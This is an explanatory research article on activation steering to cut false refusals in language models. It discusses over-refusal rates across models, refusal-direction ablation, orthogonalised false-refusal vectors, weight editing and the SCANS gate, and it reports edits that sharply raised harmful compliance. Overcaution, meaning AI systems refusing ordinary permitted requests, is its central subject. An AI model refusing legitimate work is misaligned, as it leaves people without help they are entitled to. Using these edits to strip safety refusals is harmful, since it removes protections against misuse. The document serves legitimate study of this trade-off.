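# Activation steering to reduce over-refusal of benign requests

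## Over-refusal, steering and how both are measured

Over-refusal is the tendency of a language model to refuse harmless requests. A standard example is the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which programmers ask when they want to stop a program that has hung. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 forum thread about Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, refusing this request. Such a refusal is a false refusal. Refusing a harmful request, such as one for instructions on how to kill a person, is a true refusal. The Python question is a borderline prompt, meaning a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or subject. Many papers call such prompts pseudo-harmful.

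Activation steering is one way to reduce over-refusal. It changes the numbers a model computes while it runs, without retraining the whole model. Judging whether it works requires measuring both how many more borderline prompts the model answers and how many more harmful ones. A model's compliance rate on a set of prompts is the share it answers. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have refused.

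### Why safety training produces false refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, here harmful requests paired with refusals. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) suspected that such data leads models to react to individual words rather than to the meaning of a request. If "killing" occurs in the examples almost only in violent requests, the word alone can come to trigger refusal, even in a question about killing the lights. They called this lexical overfitting but could not check for it directly, because the developers of the models they tested had published no details of the training data.

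Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, ran the training themselves, and their explanation covers more than single words. One of their harmful prompts asks how to force open a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal confidential papers. Without the theft, it is a request to open a filing cabinet and fetch some documents. Training pairs this harmless remainder with a refusal, just as it does the theft. Xue and colleagues call such remainders refusal triggers.

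To test the idea, they had GPT-4o extract the harmless part of each harmful training prompt, called the trigger, and rephrase it at three increasing distances from the original. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the triggers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them, along with 96% of the loosest rephrasings, such as a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. Training only on harmful examples is unrealistic, but even when harmless examples had a weight of 0.8 in the training objective, the model refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest rephrasings. In a related test on Llama 2, the ordinary questions that the fine-tuned model refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This result matters most for steering because it suggests that false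 refusals correspond to a pattern in the model's internal state that one might find and correct. The evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and refusals were counted by keyword.

Better training data reduces over-refusal but can also increase compliance with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues compared training on about 22,000 generic harmless examples with training on 248 that they had built from the triggers. With the smaller set, the Llama 3 model refused 59% of a hard collection of borderline prompts instead of nearly 100%, but its harmful compliance rate on another benchmark was 8% instead of 1.4%. Cui and colleagues found the same tension across 32 models from eight families: models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

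### How often models still refuse

*RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models identical prompts about biological research and counted direct and indirect refusals. The overall refusal rate was 30.2%, with individual models ranging from under 1% (Llama 3.3 70B) to about 95% (Kimi K2.6). Three models refused more than half of the prompts in the lowest risk tier, which the benchmark's designers had written as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of that tier but 51.9% of the next, riskier one, so caution about real danger cannot fully explain its refusals. Developers are unusually careful about biology, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse everyday questions.

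On broader test sets, over-refusal has fallen unevenly across model families. Cui and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b refused 96% of the hardest borderline prompts, while its successor, Llama-3.1-70B, refused 3%. Claude's refusal rate fell from 99.8% (version 2.1) to 43.8% (version 3.5 Sonnet), but Gemini's rose from 9.7% (1.0 Pro) to 88% (1.5 Pro). These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they matter here chiefly because much of the steering literature uses models of that generation.

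### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. The model's layers each add to this vector in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Steering relies on the hypothesis that some directions in activation space correspond to concepts or behaviours, so that moving an activation along one of them changes what the model does.

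Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the recipe for finding the direction of refusal that nearly all later work uses. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, where the model is about to start its reply. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

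r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means vector. Each combination of layer and token position yields one candidate. A further 32 prompts of each kind are used to select the refusal direction, which is the candidate that most reliably stops refusal when removed and causes it when added, while changing little else. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) still uses the same method and sample sizes. In its three models, the best vector came from layer 12, 15 or 20. The method contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, without borderline prompts or any check on whether a refusal was justified.

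With r in hand there are two basic operations on an activation x. Addition shifts it by a multiple of the vector:

x′ = x + αr

A positive α pushes the model towards refusal, a negative α towards compliance. Ablation removes whatever part of x lies along the direction. With r̂ for the vector r scaled to length 1,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ · x, the dot product, measures how far x extends along r̂. Arditi and colleagues apply addition at a single layer and ablation at every layer, in both cases to all tokens. They also show that an engineer can build the ablation into the model's weights once and for all, after which it costs nothing at run time.

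Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the mean activation is (4, 6) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 for the harmful mean and 2.2 for the harmless mean. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 4.5. If the Python question has the activation (4, 3), its projection is 4.8, so the model refuses it by a narrow margin.

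Addition with α = −0.5 moves the Python question to (4, 3) − (1.5, 2) = (2.5, 1). Its reading falls to 2.3, and the model answers. The harmful mean also falls by 2.5, to 4.7, so the model still refuses the average harmful prompt, but only barely, and it now answers every harmful prompt that started between 4.5 and 7.0. Ablation moves the Python question to (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84), with a reading of zero. But it also moves the harmful and harmless means to the same point, (−0.32, 0.24), because it removes exactly the difference between them. A model that decides by this reading can no longer distinguish the two groups.

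Harmless prompts in the example normally read 2.2, so ablation, which sets the reading to zero, moves even them to an unusual position. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) reports that plain ablation made one model, built on a recurrent network, produce nonsense. Resetting the reading to the harmless average instead gave coherent text in that model. In the example, this would put the Python question at (2.44, 0.92).

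Removing the general refusal direction weakens true refusal along with false refusal, and every later method tries to solve this problem. Some methods first orthogonalise the vector, which removes its overlap with another vector; others add a gate that determines for each prompt whether to steer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions across 11 sets of refusals, with safety refusals clustering apart from those in which the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. However, steering along these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal each time, so having distinct directions is not enough to control each kind of refusal independently.

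### The test sets and their labels

A refusal is false only if the prompt is harmless, so any measure of over-refusal depends on who judged the prompts. XSTest is the easiest case, because its prompts are so plain that few people would dispute the labels, even though Röttger and colleagues relied on their own judgement. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games and definitions. To catch models that answer everything, they also made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe contrasts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Prompts this plain can leave a steering method little to improve. Cui and colleagues report that Llama-3-70b already answers nearly all the safe ones. OKTest, from *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), is a similar set of 350 safe questions. Seven models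 of its time refused 32% of them on average.

OR-Bench is far larger, and language models labelled its prompts. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write toxic requests in ten categories and rewrite each as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. If they flagged a prompt, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt was kept if the three models judged the answer safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. Most steering papers use a subset called OR-Bench-Hard-1K, which contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected.

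Against expert labels, the three voters accepted 96% of the safe prompts but also passed 16% of the toxic ones as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the candidate prompts are toxic, about 1.8% of the accepted set is mislabelled, and they put the actual toxic share below 10%. That error rate is low for the full set of 80,000 prompts, but the rate in OR-Bench-Hard is probably well above 1.8%, because the hard subset keeps only prompts that models refused, and models are more likely to refuse a toxic prompt than a harmless one. A rate of 1.8% across 80,000 prompts would mean about 1,400 mislabelled prompts, more than the hard subset contains, though how many ended up there is unknown. Some of the "recovered" answers in later experiments may therefore be answers to requests that should have been refused.

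*Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (2024) describes PHTest, a set of 3,260 automatically generated prompts. Controversial prompts have a separate label because harmfulness is often ambiguous. Some prompts contain no sensitive words, so the set is useful for checking whether a method only corrects for vocabulary.

Harmful requests usually come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and JailbreakBench, which has 100 misuse behaviours in ten groups based on OpenAI's usage policies and a matching set of benign ones. Steering papers often use AdvBench to compute the vector and JailbreakBench to test it, so that the two sets of prompts do not overlap. The basic requests in both state the harmful aim outright, and safety-trained models refuse nearly all of them even before steering. A low rate of harmful compliance on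 these requests does not show how a steered model would respond to adversarial prompts, which disguise or reframe the same aims.

### Detecting a refusal

The cheapest way to detect refusals is string matching, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It can mistake an answer for a refusal. In the XSTest study, GPT-4's helpful reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster counted as a refusal because it began with condolences. String matching also counts gibberish, and refusals that use none of the listed phrases, as answers. The broken output that Marshall and colleagues got from ablation would have passed as full compliance.

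A second language model can serve as judge instead. It handles varied wording better, but its own safety training can make it refuse the task. In the XSTest study, GPT-4 declined to classify 11 replies because they were too harmful. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) also raises the concern that judges might refuse, and therefore uses string matching followed by human review. Human rating is the standard for evaluating the other methods. Röttger and colleagues had two of three authors label each reply, and the raters agreed on 94% to 98% of replies, depending on the model. They then ran both automatic methods on the same replies. The table gives the combined percentage of full and partial refusals.

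| Model | Safe prompts: human / strings / GPT-4 | Unsafe prompts: human / strings / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with system prompt | 59.6 / 48.4 / 36.0 | 100 / 98 / 85 |
| Llama 2, without system prompt | 29.6 / 26.8 / 16.0 | 100 / 95.5 / 73 |
| Mistral 7B, with guardrail prompt | 18.8 / 15.2 / 9.6 | 96.5 / 67 / 68.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 / 13.2 / 6.4 | 99.5 / 96 / 88 |

All three methods rank the models in roughly the same order, but they don't agree closely enough for steering research, which often needs to detect whether harmful compliance rose by two or three percentage points. Human raters found that the Mistral model fully answered only 3.5% of unsafe prompts, whereas string matching would have put harmful compliance at 33%. On safe prompts, much of the disagreement comes from partial refusals, in which the model protests and then helps.

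Later studies are somewhat more favourable to keyword matching. Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching and GPT-4 differed by 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, checked part of their results by hand and found that string matching caught most refusals of borderline prompts but left a minor gap on harmful ones. For their main safety results they used WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies and refusals. Arditi and colleagues likewise pair string matching with a classifier, Llama Guard 2, which checks whether the reply contains anything harmful. Both measures are needed to detect when a steered model has stopped refusing but still says nothing dangerous.

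### Answers recovered per harmful answer added

Percentages from separate test sets do not show what a change would mean in use, because the two kinds of prompt do not arrive in equal numbers. Take an invented mix of 1,000 borderline and 100 harmful prompts. Suppose that steering raises the compliance rate from 40% to 70% on the borderline prompts and from 2% to 5% on the harmful ones. The model now answers 700 borderline prompts instead of 400, and 5 harmful prompts instead of 2. That is 300 recovered answers for 3 more harmful ones, or 100 to 1. With the same rates and other invented mixes the result looks quite different:

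| Borderline prompts | Harmful prompts | Answers recovered | Harmful answers added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 3 | 100 to 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 3 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 1 to 1 |

So the same steering vector could suit a coding assistant but be a poor choice for a public service that attracts many malicious users. The ratio also counts all answers equally, although one set of instructions for a weapon may do more harm than any number of recovered answers about Python do good.

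Measurement error also affects the ratio. On a test set of 100 harmful prompts, a rise from 2% to 5% is a difference of three replies, and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0% to 7% and 2% to 11%, overlap widely. Labeling errors can matter even more. If 18 of the 1,000 borderline prompts were actually harmful and steering made the model answer all of them, steering would add 282 good answers and 21 harmful ones, and the ratio would drop from 100:1 to about 13:1.

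## Ablating a false-refusal vector

Ablating the general refusal direction removes true refusals along with false ones, so Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for a vector specific to false refusals. They extracted one such vector for each model and ablated it, without any training. The edit is the same for every prompt, unlike SCANS, which classifies each prompt before steering. They tested the method on five models from 2023 and 2024. Llama-2-7B shows the risks most clearly, because it refuses most borderline prompts before any edit and the first version of the method nearly destroyed its safety training.

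### Finding the vector

The recipe is the difference-in-means method of Arditi and colleagues with one group of prompts exchanged. In place of harmful prompts, Wang and colleagues use 128 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard that the model has refused. The false-refusal vector is

f = (mean activation on refused borderline prompts) − (mean activation on ordinary harmless prompts)

The vector is specific to the model because the prompts must be ones that this model refuses. The approach doesn't need hand-written pairs, such as killing a person and killing a Python process, although Jiang, a co-author of a rival method, and colleagues object that it does. The formula compares two averages, so the prompts need no partners, and language models wrote the ones in OR-Bench.

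Getting enough refusals to estimate the vector is a more serious requirement. Llama-3.1-70B refused only 3% of OR-Bench-Hard, which yields about 30 refusals. For such a model, one would need another source of borderline prompts or have to estimate the vector from far fewer examples. There is also less to gain from steering a model that refuses so few of these prompts.

Every combination of layer and token position again gives one candidate vector. A model with 32 layers and five usable positions would have 160 of them, and many will do little or will damage the model. Wang and colleagues rank the candidates by a refusal score on 32 validation prompts. The score, which Arditi and colleagues also used, avoids generating and judging whole replies. It looks only at the first token of the reply and compares the probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot", with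 the probability of everything else:

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the total probability of the refusal tokens. If P is 0.9 before ablation, the score is about 2.2. If ablating a candidate brings P down to 0.2, the score falls to about −1.4. The best candidate is the one whose removal lowers the score most.

A low score can also mean that the model has broken. A model that opens its replies with random symbols gives almost no probability to "I", and so would look like a model cured of over-refusal. For this reason Wang and colleagues drop any candidate that shifts the first-token probabilities too far. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

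D = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

where p is the distribution before ablation, q is the distribution after it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Arditi and colleagues computed it on harmless prompts, where a good edit should change almost nothing. The filter catches gross damage at the start of a reply. It can't detect a model that opens normally and then reasons worse, which takes separate tests of general ability.

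### Why the raw vector failed

The first attempt on Llama-2-7B ablated the best-ranked vector, and harmful compliance rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. The model answered 59 of the 128 harmful test prompts instead of 3, a change far too large to be due to chance.

The vector's construction explains the failure. The true-refusal vector t is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Both f and t start from the same harmless mean and point towards prompts that the model refuses. Borderline prompts also share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones, and a few OR-Bench prompts are in fact harmful. So f contains whatever the two kinds of refusal have in common, and ablating it removes that common part on every prompt, including harmful ones that the model should refuse.

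### Removing the overlap

Orthogonalisation takes the common part out of f before the ablation. With t̂ for t scaled to length 1, the overlap is the dot product t̂ · f, and the corrected vector is

f′ = f − (t̂ · f) t̂

Taking the dot product of both sides with t̂ gives t̂ · f − t̂ · f = 0, because t̂ · t̂ is 1. The corrected vector therefore has no component along the true-refusal direction. The ablation then uses f̂′, which is f′ scaled to length 1:

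x′ = x − (f̂′ · x) f̂′

After the edit, the component of x along t̂ is t̂ · x − (f̂′ · x)(t̂ · f̂′). The last factor is zero, so the edit doesn't change this component.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the benefit of this. The first coordinate lies along the true-refusal direction, and the second lies along something else that also makes the model refuse, perhaps alarming vocabulary. The model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 5. The mean is (1, 1) for harmless prompts, (7, 1) for harmful prompts and (4, 5) for refused borderline prompts. These add up to 2, 8 and 9, so the model answers the first group and refuses the other two.

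Here t = (6, 0) and f = (3, 4). Ablating f moves the harmful mean to (4, −3), whose coordinates total 1, and the model answers. Orthogonalising f against t removes its first coordinate, leaving f′ = (0, 4). Ablating f′ sets the second coordinate of each mean to zero. The harmful mean becomes (7, 0), which the model still refuses, and the borderline mean becomes (4, 0), which it now answers.

The example works because the invented model uses two signals. If it decided by the first coordinate alone, ablating f′ could not correct any false refusals, since that coordinate never changes. Whether real models use a second signal has to be tested, and Llama-2-7B fairly clearly does. Ablating the orthogonalised vector raised its compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 14.8% to 65.6%, while harmful compliance was 3.1%. A large share of its false refusals must therefore depend on something outside the average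 difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | Change in points | Harmful answers out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.3% | – | 3 |
| Raw vector ablated | 46.1% | +43.8 | 59 |
| Orthogonalised vector ablated | 3.1% | +0.8 | 4 |

The algebra guarantees only that the component along t̂ is unchanged at the point of the edit. Later layers compute new values from the edited activation and need not preserve the orthogonality, so that component can still drift. The vector t is also an average, so a harmful prompt that the model refuses for a less typical reason may depend on the component that the edit deletes. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that refusal of adversarial prompts weakened in all four models they applied this method to.

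### How large the harmful increase is

The rise from 2.3% to 3.1% is a difference of one reply, from 3 to 4 out of 128. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.5% to 7% for the first rate and about 1% to 8% for the second. An 80% chance of detecting so small a rise with separate samples would require around 6,400 harmful prompts for each version of the model.

Running both versions on the same prompts helps because one can count the prompts whose outcome changed. But a net change of one can result from several changes in opposite directions. Even if steering turned one refusal into an answer and changed nothing else, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 4%. On the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6% even if no outcome changed.

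This affects the number of answers recovered per harmful answer added. If OR-Bench-Hard's test set also has 128 prompts, as seems likely from the decimals in the rates, the model answered 19 prompts before steering and 84 after. With equal numbers of borderline and harmful prompts, steering would then recover 65 answers for each harmful one added. If the true harmful increase were 4 points, the ratio would be about 13 to 1.

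A later comparison is less favourable. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same gain for this method on Llama-2-7B, from 14.8% to 65.5%, but a rise in harmful compliance from 1.6% to 5.5%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the harmful test sets differ. The original test found a single extra harmful reply, which could not rule out an increase of 3.9 points.

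The gain may be inflated because the vector comes from refused OR-Bench-Hard prompts and its best result is on other prompts from the same collection. Mislabelled prompts in OR-Bench may also inflate it. XSTest is a better check for both problems because its prompts are hand-written.

The XSTest result for Llama-2-7B is unclear. Wang and colleagues report 57.6% in one table and 42.4% in the next. The two numbers add up to exactly 100, so one table may list a refusal rate as a compliance rate, although a difference in settings could produce the same pair by coincidence. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. Jiang and colleagues also give 42.4% as the compliance rate, against 13.6% without steering, but they may have reused the figure instead of measuring it again. The lower number is safer to use. It would mean a gain of about 29 points on XSTest, compared with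 51 on OR-Bench-Hard, so the vector also works on another kind of prompt, but with a much smaller effect.

### Partial orthogonalisation

Full orthogonalisation protects everything along the true-refusal direction, including the part that contributes to false refusals. After the edit, Llama-2-7B still refused about a third of OR-Bench-Hard. Someone who wants more of these answers can remove only part of the overlap, using a coefficient λ:

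f(λ) = f − λ (t̂ · f) t̂

Setting λ = 1 gives full orthogonalisation, and λ = 0 gives the raw vector. In between, the vector keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its original component along t̂, so with a lower λ the ablation weakens true refusal more and makes the model more permissive.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a question about a fish's head, which they ask a model at λ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The question tests calibration well because cooks ask such things, but the same words about a person would be alarming. The invented two-dimensional model shows the mechanism at the same three settings. There, a question like the fish one has the activation (5.5, 4), which is closer to the harmful mean than the average borderline prompt is. The table shows the sum of the two coordinates after each ablation, and the invented model refuses when that sum is above 5.

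| Setting | Average borderline prompt | More alarming harmless question | Average harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| λ = 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| λ = 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| λ = 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| λ = 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With full orthogonalisation, the invented model still refuses the alarming question. At λ = 0.8 it answers that question and still refuses the average harmful prompt, though many milder harmful prompts will now fall below the refusal threshold. At λ = 0.6 it answers the average harmful prompt too. The values of λ at which these changes happen depend on how much f and t overlap and on how far each kind of prompt lies from the threshold. Both differ between models, so a value of λ that is safe in one model may be unsafe in another.

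In the earlier test, Llama-2-7B's harmful compliance was 3.1% at λ = 1 and 46.1% at λ = 0, but it may not rise linearly between them. A small reduction in λ may barely raise it while most harmful prompts are still well above the threshold, and the next reduction may raise it a lot. So anyone who uses the coefficient has to measure harmful compliance at each setting, on a set large enough to show a rise of a few points. With only 100 prompts, the settings being compared would often differ by two or three replies.

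Adjusting the coefficient λ also can't target particular kinds of false refusal, because it changes how much of a single vector the ablation removes on every prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found several distinct directions behind different kinds of refusal. If false refusals also share no single direction, some will remain at any safe value of λ.

### Adding caution back

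After ablating the false-refusal vector, Wang and colleagues also tried adding the true-refusal vector to the activations to make the model more cautious again. This restored refusals but reduced the model's general ability.

The difference between the two operations probably explains this. Ablation barely changes the activation of a prompt that has little of the component, whereas addition shifts every prompt's activation by the same amount. In the invented example, adding a fifth of t moves both a harmful prompt and an algebra question 1.2 further in the direction of refusal. The model may still answer the algebra question, but its later layers now receive an activation unlike those that occurred in training.

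Ablation can also have such side effects. Wang and colleagues report that their edit does not harm general capabilities, but in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems fell from 14.6% to 9.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.6 points. The model solved few MATH problems even before the edit, but it solved over a third fewer afterward, a loss that a multiple-choice knowledge test would not have revealed.

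### Writing the edit into the weights

The weight edit that Arditi and colleagues devised for the refusal direction works for the false-refusal vector too. The activation that passes from layer to layer is a running sum: it starts as the token's embedding, and each attention block and each feed-forward block adds its output. Most of these outputs have the form W a, where a is an intermediate vector and W is the block's output matrix. Removing the component along a unit vector v gives

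W a − v (v · W a) = (W − v vᵀ W) a

The expression in brackets on the right is a matrix of the same size as W, so replacing W with it gives the ablated output directly. If one edits the embeddings, every output matrix and any bias terms in this way, nothing the model adds to the running sum has a component along v, so the sum never has one. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as ablating v at every layer while the model runs.

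The edited model has as many parameters as the original and performs the same number of operations, so running it takes no extra compute. It also works with any software that runs the original. Applying the ablation during generation instead of editing the weights does add compute, which is presumably why Jiang and colleagues measured 1.78 seconds per prompt with this method and 1.60 without it on Llama-3.1-8B.

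Partial orthogonalisation can be written into the weights in the same way, with f(λ) in place of v. But this fixes λ, so a service that needs one setting for a public chatbot and another for verified professionals must store two copies of the model or ablate at run time. The equivalence also requires the edit to be identical for every prompt, so a method that first decides whether a prompt needs steering can't be reduced to a single change of weights in this way.

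## SCANS: judging the prompt before steering

Vector ablation edits the model in the same way for every prompt, so it can preserve refusals of harmful prompts only if they depend little on the deleted direction. A gate is a rule or classifier that instead decides for each prompt whether to steer, which way, or how strongly. If the gate classifies a harmful prompt correctly, that prompt is never steered towards compliance, so safety depends on how often the gate is right.

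Without such a check, steering can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a steering vector meant to make models more compliant lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from the SorryBench collection from 85% to 79% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 53% for Gemma-7B.

*SCANS* (Safety-Conscious Activation Steering; Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) combines the ordinary refusal vector with a gate based on the model's own activations. Selective steering has since become common enough that *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses three other methods of this type as baselines.

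### Building the vector and choosing the layers

The refusal vector is again a difference in means. Cao and colleagues computed one vector r for each layer from the last-token activations of 64 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 64 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They used no borderline prompts, so r represents refusal in general, and only the gate can separate false refusals from true ones. AdvBench consists mostly of commands and TruthfulQA of questions, so r may also encode some of that difference.

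To decide which layers to steer, Cao and colleagues projected the steering vectors onto the vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector stored for that token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely. Applying the same operation to a steering vector shows which tokens it promotes. For Llama-2-7B, they divided the 32 layers into three blocks, extracted the main direction shared by the vectors in each block, and listed its ten highest-scoring tokens. The list for layers 10 to 20 included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot". The lists for the earlier and later layers contained only unrelated fragments.

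This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Six of the ten tokens from the middle layers have no clear connection to refusal. The list of tokens from the early layers is unreadable, but that doesn't show that those layers play no part, because an early activation passes through many more layers before the model turns it into words.

Steering each block of layers in turn was a better test. Steering the early layers raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.8 to 2,946. Perplexity was slightly lower with the late layers steered than with the middle ones (8.2 against 9.3), but the model still refused 7.0% of the safe questions in OKTest, compared with 0.3% for middle-layer steering. Cao and colleagues therefore steer layers 10 to 20 in models with 7 billion parameters and layers 16 to 26 in models with 13 billion.

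### How the gate works

The simplest gate would compare a prompt's last activation with the average for harmful prompts. Cao and colleagues expected this to fail on borderline prompts, because the last activation may already encode the coming refusal and so resemble that of a harmful prompt. Their solution is to append a positive opening such as "Sure" to the prompt and measure how the activation changes. At each layer, the change is

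c = (activation at the end of the prompt) − (activation at the end of "Sure")

This type of language model processes text from left to right, so the appended word can't affect the first of these activations. The second reflects what the model computes when an agreeable opening follows the prompt. "Sure" leads towards a helpful answer after a safe prompt and towards a harmful answer after a harmful one, so Cao and colleagues reasoned that the change from the first activation to the second would differ between safe and harmful prompts.

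They average c over the 64 harmful prompts to obtain a reference change d for each layer. For a new prompt, the gate computes the cosine similarity between its change and the reference,

cos(c, d) = (c · d) / (|c| |d|)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The prompt's score s is the average similarity over a range of layers, 10 to 31 in the smaller models.

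Take an invented layer in which d = (3, 4). A prompt with the change (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while one with the change (5, 0) has 15/25 = 0.6. If the second prompt's similarity is 0.7 and 0.8 in two further layers, its score is 0.7. The threshold T for the smaller models is about 0.75, so the gate classifies this prompt as harmless. The steering follows from the classification:

x′ = x − αr if s < T (away from refusal)

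x′ = x + αr if s ≥ T (towards refusal)

For the Llama-2 models, α is 3.5. The vector r is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so steering moves the activation three and a half times that distance in each of eleven layers. At this strength, the gate's decision largely determines whether the model refuses. As α varied from 1.5 to 4, the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts stayed between 9.2% and 10.8%. With α at 10, Llama-2-7B started to answer a question about the meaning of a word, then got stuck repeating "common". Cao and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 4.

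The rule steers every prompt in one direction or the other, even a question that the model would have answered anyway.

### Why harmlessness can be visible before a refusal

The gate can correct a false refusal only if the model's activations contain some sign that the prompt is harmless even when the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a sign in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

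A chat model receives each prompt inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the template. The model has read the whole request by both points, but when the researchers left out the closing template tokens, Llama-2-7B refused 85.3% of AdvBench prompts instead of 100%, and Llama-3-8B refused 58.9% instead of 96%. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form only once the model reads those closing tokens.

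At each position they computed two averages, one for harmful prompts that the model refused and one for harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored other prompts by

cos(x, refused harmful average) − cos(x, answered harmless average)

A positive score means that the activation x is closer to the harmful group. Ordinary prompts can't show whether the score tracks harmfulness or refusal, because the model nearly always refuses harmful prompts and answers safe ones. The model's mistakes are more informative, namely the safe XSTest prompts that it refused and the harmful prompts that it answered. Their average scores were as follows.

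| Prompts | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Closer to the harmless group | Closer to the refused group |
| Harmful but answered | Closer to the harmful group | Closer to the answered group |

So when these models refuse a harmless question, their activations at the end of the instruction still tend to resemble those of harmless prompts. The activations a few tokens later resemble those of refused prompts.

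Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the instruction, moved the answers from the correct "No" towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, computed at the end of the template, mostly left them at "No". If both directions encoded refusal, they should have pushed the answers the same way. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama-2-7B.

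A detector that used the score at the end of the instruction correctly classified 100% of the refused harmless prompts for Llama-2-7B, 91.6% for Qwen2-7B and 78.5% for Llama-3-8B. It was much less reliable on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The Llama-3 and Qwen2 versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, while the Llama-2 version caught 73% but also flagged most of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small, narrow set of prompts used to compute their averages. SCANS could have the same weakness, since its reference comes from 64 prompts in a single collection.

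These results make the SCANS gate plausible but don't show exactly what it measures. Zhao and colleagues didn't test SCANS, whose gate uses the change in activation between two positions instead of the activation at a single position. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the separation may differ in larger ones.

### Results on four models

Cao and colleagues tested two Llama-2 chat models and two versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2. They counted refusals by string matching, and three hired raters found similar rates for the two smaller models. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, before and after steering.

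| Model | XSTest, safe | OKTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | AdvBench, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0 → 9.2 | 53.7 → 0.3 | 100 → 93.5 | 100 → 99.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.4 → 7.2 | 20.3 → 0.3 | 99.5 → 97.5 | 99.8 → 98.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.8 → 5.6 | 19.0 → 3.0 | 88.0 → 87.0 | 97.4 → 99.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.8 → 9.2 | 19.3 → 3.3 | 98.0 → 93.5 | 99.8 → 99.8 |

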